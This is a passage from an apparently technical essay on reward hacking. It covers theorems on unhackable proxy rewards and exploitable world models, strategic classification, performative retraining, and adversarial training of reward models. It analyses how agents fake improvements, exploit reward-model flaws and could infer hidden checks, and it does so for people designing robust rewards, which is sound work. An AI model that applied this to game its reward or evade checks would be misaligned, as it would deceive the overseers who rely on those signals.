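J_U(π′) > J_U(π) and J_V(π′) < J_V(π).

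If no such pair exists, a policy change that raises the average proxy can never lower the average target, so the rewards are unhackable.

Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can fail this standard. Suppose answers A, B and C have target values of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy scores of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives B averages 2 on the proxy and 1 on the target. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the mixed policy to the constant one therefore raises the average proxy score but lowers the average target value.

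Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. The proof relies on average reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state.

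The result still holds if we consider only good policies, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score contains an open set. The set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state also contains one.

The outlook is better for a finite list of policies. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because a choice that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. The first proxy is unhackable only while the robot's choices are deterministic. If the robot can randomise, always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner but scores 0.5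 on that proxy, while always cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies if at least two of them differ in how often they take some action in some state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one line. Any reward that varies along a line ranks the policies in one order or its reverse, so two such rewards either agree completely or conflict.

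The theorem is consistent with the earlier guarantee that a calibrated reward with a stable relation to the target forecasts V correctly. If that guarantee holds for every policy in a set, the average reward equals the average V for each policy, so the two rank the policies identically. But such a set rarely contains an open set, because if two outputs share their features and differ in V, shifting even a little probability from one to the other changes the average V and leaves the average reward unchanged. An adversarial agent looks for such shifts, which the guarantee excludes.

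Skalse and colleagues caution that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts any reversal, however small, even between policies that training would never find. The theorem therefore does not estimate the damage from an invariant reward. It does rule out proving safety from the reward alone when the policy can vary freely.

### The same problem in a model of the world

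An agent may also plan with a world model, a learned prediction of what its actions will lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation like hacking, but with two world models in place of two rewards. A pair of models is exploitable if one ranks policy π above π′ and the other ranks π′ above π. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every pair is exploitable unless the two models rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value.

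The earlier proof does not apply here, because a policy's value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares the directions in which small policy changes raise the value under each model. If these directions agree everywhere, the models rank all policies alike. Otherwise, some small policy change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee an unexploitable model.

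The paper also gives a positive result for a designer who can tolerate small reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. No two policies exist that the models rank in opposite ways by more than ε each, provided the effective planning horizon is at most

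[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A model a hundred times as accurate extends it to 101 steps. This bound holds for every set of policies, regardless of who chooses the policy or why. But it covers only prediction errors, and even a perfect world model would not fix a reward that ignores part of what the designer wants.

### When raising the score means improving

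The strongest argument for relying on invariance comes from strategic classification, the study of people who change their features once they know the rule that will judge them. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) model each person as weighing a better score against the difficulty of changing. They say a rule incentivises improvement if these responses raise the average value of the target, and gaming if they don't.

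In the running example, a software company scores applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If skill leads people to contribute, extra contributions raise the score without improving skill. But if contributing builds skill, applicants who contribute to raise their score become better engineers. A self-interested agent could therefore improve the target by pursuing a reward based on the target's real causes.

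*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) gives a result for classifiers that use only features which cause the outcome and are independent of its unobserved causes. When users respond to such a classifier, the mix of feature values changes, but the chance of a good outcome at any given value stays the same, even though the users know the rule. The earlier guarantee needs this stable relation. If the features merely correlate with the outcome, both the mix and the relation can change, because users who change their features keep their old outcomes.

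The independence condition matters more for the forecast than for the improvement. Suppose V = C + N, where N is an unobserved cause that equals half of a person's original C. In the training data, people with C = 2 have V = 3. Somebody who starts at C = 0 and raises it to 2 reaches V = 2, so the improvement is real but the forecast is one point too high.

Two further conditions apply. First, users in this model respond to their observed features, so unlike the agent in the shared-features argument, they cannot choose based on something only they can see. Second, the change in the causal feature must be real. If an agent can make coursework look better without learning more, the reward depends on a measurement of the cause, which the agent can fake.

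The outcome then depends on how much effort real and fake improvements take. Suppose an agent has 6 units of effort, each point of real improvement takes 3 units, and the reward counts real and fake points equally.

| Cost of faking a point | What the agent does | Rise in score | Rise in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fakes 6 points | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | fakes 3 points | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | improves by 2 points | 2 | 2 |

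Checks that raise the cost of faking from 1 to 2 halve the rise in the score but don't improve the target. The target improves only once faking costs more than improving. The score is also lowest then, so a designer who judged the checks by the score would abandon them. Random inspections could raise the cost enough. If inspectors catch one faked point in ten and impose a penalty of 30 units for it, the expected cost of faking rises from 1 to 4.

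If the reward can distinguish a fake from the real thing, making the reward invariant to the fake deters the agent just as making the fake too hard to produce would. An agent gains nothing from padding if the reward gives no credit for it, however easy padding is. If the fake and the real thing share the features that the reward uses, all that matters is how hard the fake is to produce compared with the real thing.

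Even a reward that ignores causes altogether can lead agents to improve, depending on their costs. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a feature X causes V, V causes a consequence Z, and the score depends only on Z. Suppose raising Z alone by a point costs 1, but raising X and Z together by a point each costs 0.5. The agent does best by raising both, and V rises by a point. With other costs, raising Z could cost less if the agent also lowered X, and V would fall. Knowing which features are causal is therefore not enough to predict whether agents will improve.

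Designing such incentives still takes causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with a reliable procedure for finding rules that incentivise improvement could use it to work out the direction of cause and effect between related variables. For each pair, they choose a cost function that lets an agent change only the first variable. If some rule then improves the second variable, the first causes the second. The proof assumes that some change to each cause would improve its effect on average. They stress that designing good incentives is still possible, but unlikely to succeed without causal reasoning.

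Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested their ideas on two real datasets, card fraud and spam, with simulated users and changes in outcomes. They compared ordinary training, training that anticipates users' moves but assumes outcomes stay fixed, and their own method, which also estimates how outcomes change.

| Method | Accuracy, card fraud | Accuracy, spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.7% | 75.4% |
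| Anticipates moves only | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Anticipates moves and changed outcomes | 86.6% | 92.4% |

The spam test included one causal feature that helped within the range of the original data and did harm beyond it. By rewarding this feature, the method that anticipated only users' moves led them into extremal Goodhart. It pushed 7.2% of users from a good outcome to a bad one, and it appeared to be 91.2% accurate when its true accuracy was 84.0%.

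In the fraud test, a version of their method that also encouraged exploration raised the share of good outcomes by 12.2 percentage points, but it left users worse off on average once their costs were counted. A rule that makes people improve may still require more effort than the improvement is worth to them.

### A reward that stays correct once agents respond

If agents respond to every new reward, a designer can keep retraining on their latest behaviour. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this process in *Performative Prediction* (2020) for predictions that influence what they predict. They call a predictor performatively stable if its forecasts match the outcomes that follow from using it. Retraining a stable predictor on the data it generates returns the same predictor.

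Suppose a reward model gives 500-word answers a reward r equal to their average V in the latest data. Agents pad more as r rises, which lowers the average V of these answers to 2 − 0.5r. Before any reward, the average is 2, so the designer sets r = 2. Padding then lowers the average to 1, and the designer sets r = 1. The next averages are 1.5 and 1.25, and the process settles at r ≈ 1.33. At that point, the reward equals the average V of the answers that agents write in response to it.

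Retraining does not always settle on a value. If agents respond three times as strongly, so that the average is 2 − 1.5r, the designer sets r to 2, then −1, then 3.5, and the swings keep growing. Retraining moves away from the stable value at r = 0.8. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) summarises the usual conditions for convergence, which are that the training loss curves upwards strongly enough and the population responds only weakly to the predictions. It also proves that methods that minimise regret (the gap between their loss and that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight) lead to stability without any assumption about how people respond.

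Some cases have no single stable reward. Suppose agents fake a score whenever the reward gives it any weight, and their faking makes the score uninformative. Retraining then removes the weight. Agents stop faking the score, so it becomes informative again and the next retraining restores the weight.

A stable reward only has to be right in the one environment that its own use creates, while an invariant reward has to be right across a set of environments. A stable reward can therefore use a spurious feature, as long as it accounts for the resulting manipulation.

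A reward can be right about that environment even if the environment is bad. At r = 1.33, long answers are worth less than the 2 points they were worth before anyone rewarded them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes a stable predictor from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error on the data it induces. But error only measures how accurate the forecasts are, and it could be low even if the reward made every answer equally bad, because their quality would then be easy to forecast.

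Horowitz and Rosenfeld's experiments suggest that naive retraining is a weak defence. They retrained a classifier over ten rounds, each time on users who had responded to the previous version. It reached 75.8% accuracy on card fraud and 77.2% on spam, and on spam it got worse over the rounds. Retraining on causal features alone did improve over time, but much less than their full method, which also used the correlated features and estimated what users had looked like before they responded. Discarding the non-causal features lowered accuracy here, even though users were actively gaming the classifier.

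### Attacking the reward before the agent does

A designer can also look for exploits before deployment. In adversarial training, an attacker searches for outputs that the reward overrates, and the designer adds them to the training data with correct labels. Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automate the search by training a policy with reinforcement learning to write low-quality answers that receive high rewards. They report that language models trained more stably when their reward models had been trained on these answers.

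This method complements invariant training because an attacker that finds long, empty answers with high scores provides an environment in which length does not predict quality.

However, an average improvement may give little protection against an agent that knows the reward. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 distinct flaws, all equally easy to exploit, and adversarial training repairs 990 of them. An output is now 99% less likely to hit a flaw by accident, but an agent that searches for flaws needs only one of the remaining ten. The designer's attacker therefore has to be about as good at searching as the agent and look for the same kinds of output.

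If a fabricated proof and a valid proof have the same features, labelling the fabricated one as bad lowers the score of both. As with rewritten test scores, the designer then needs another source of information, such as a proof checker or an expert who reads a random sample. Keeping that check out of the reward makes it harder for the agent to learn what the check detects, but the agent can still infer this if it sees the results often enough.
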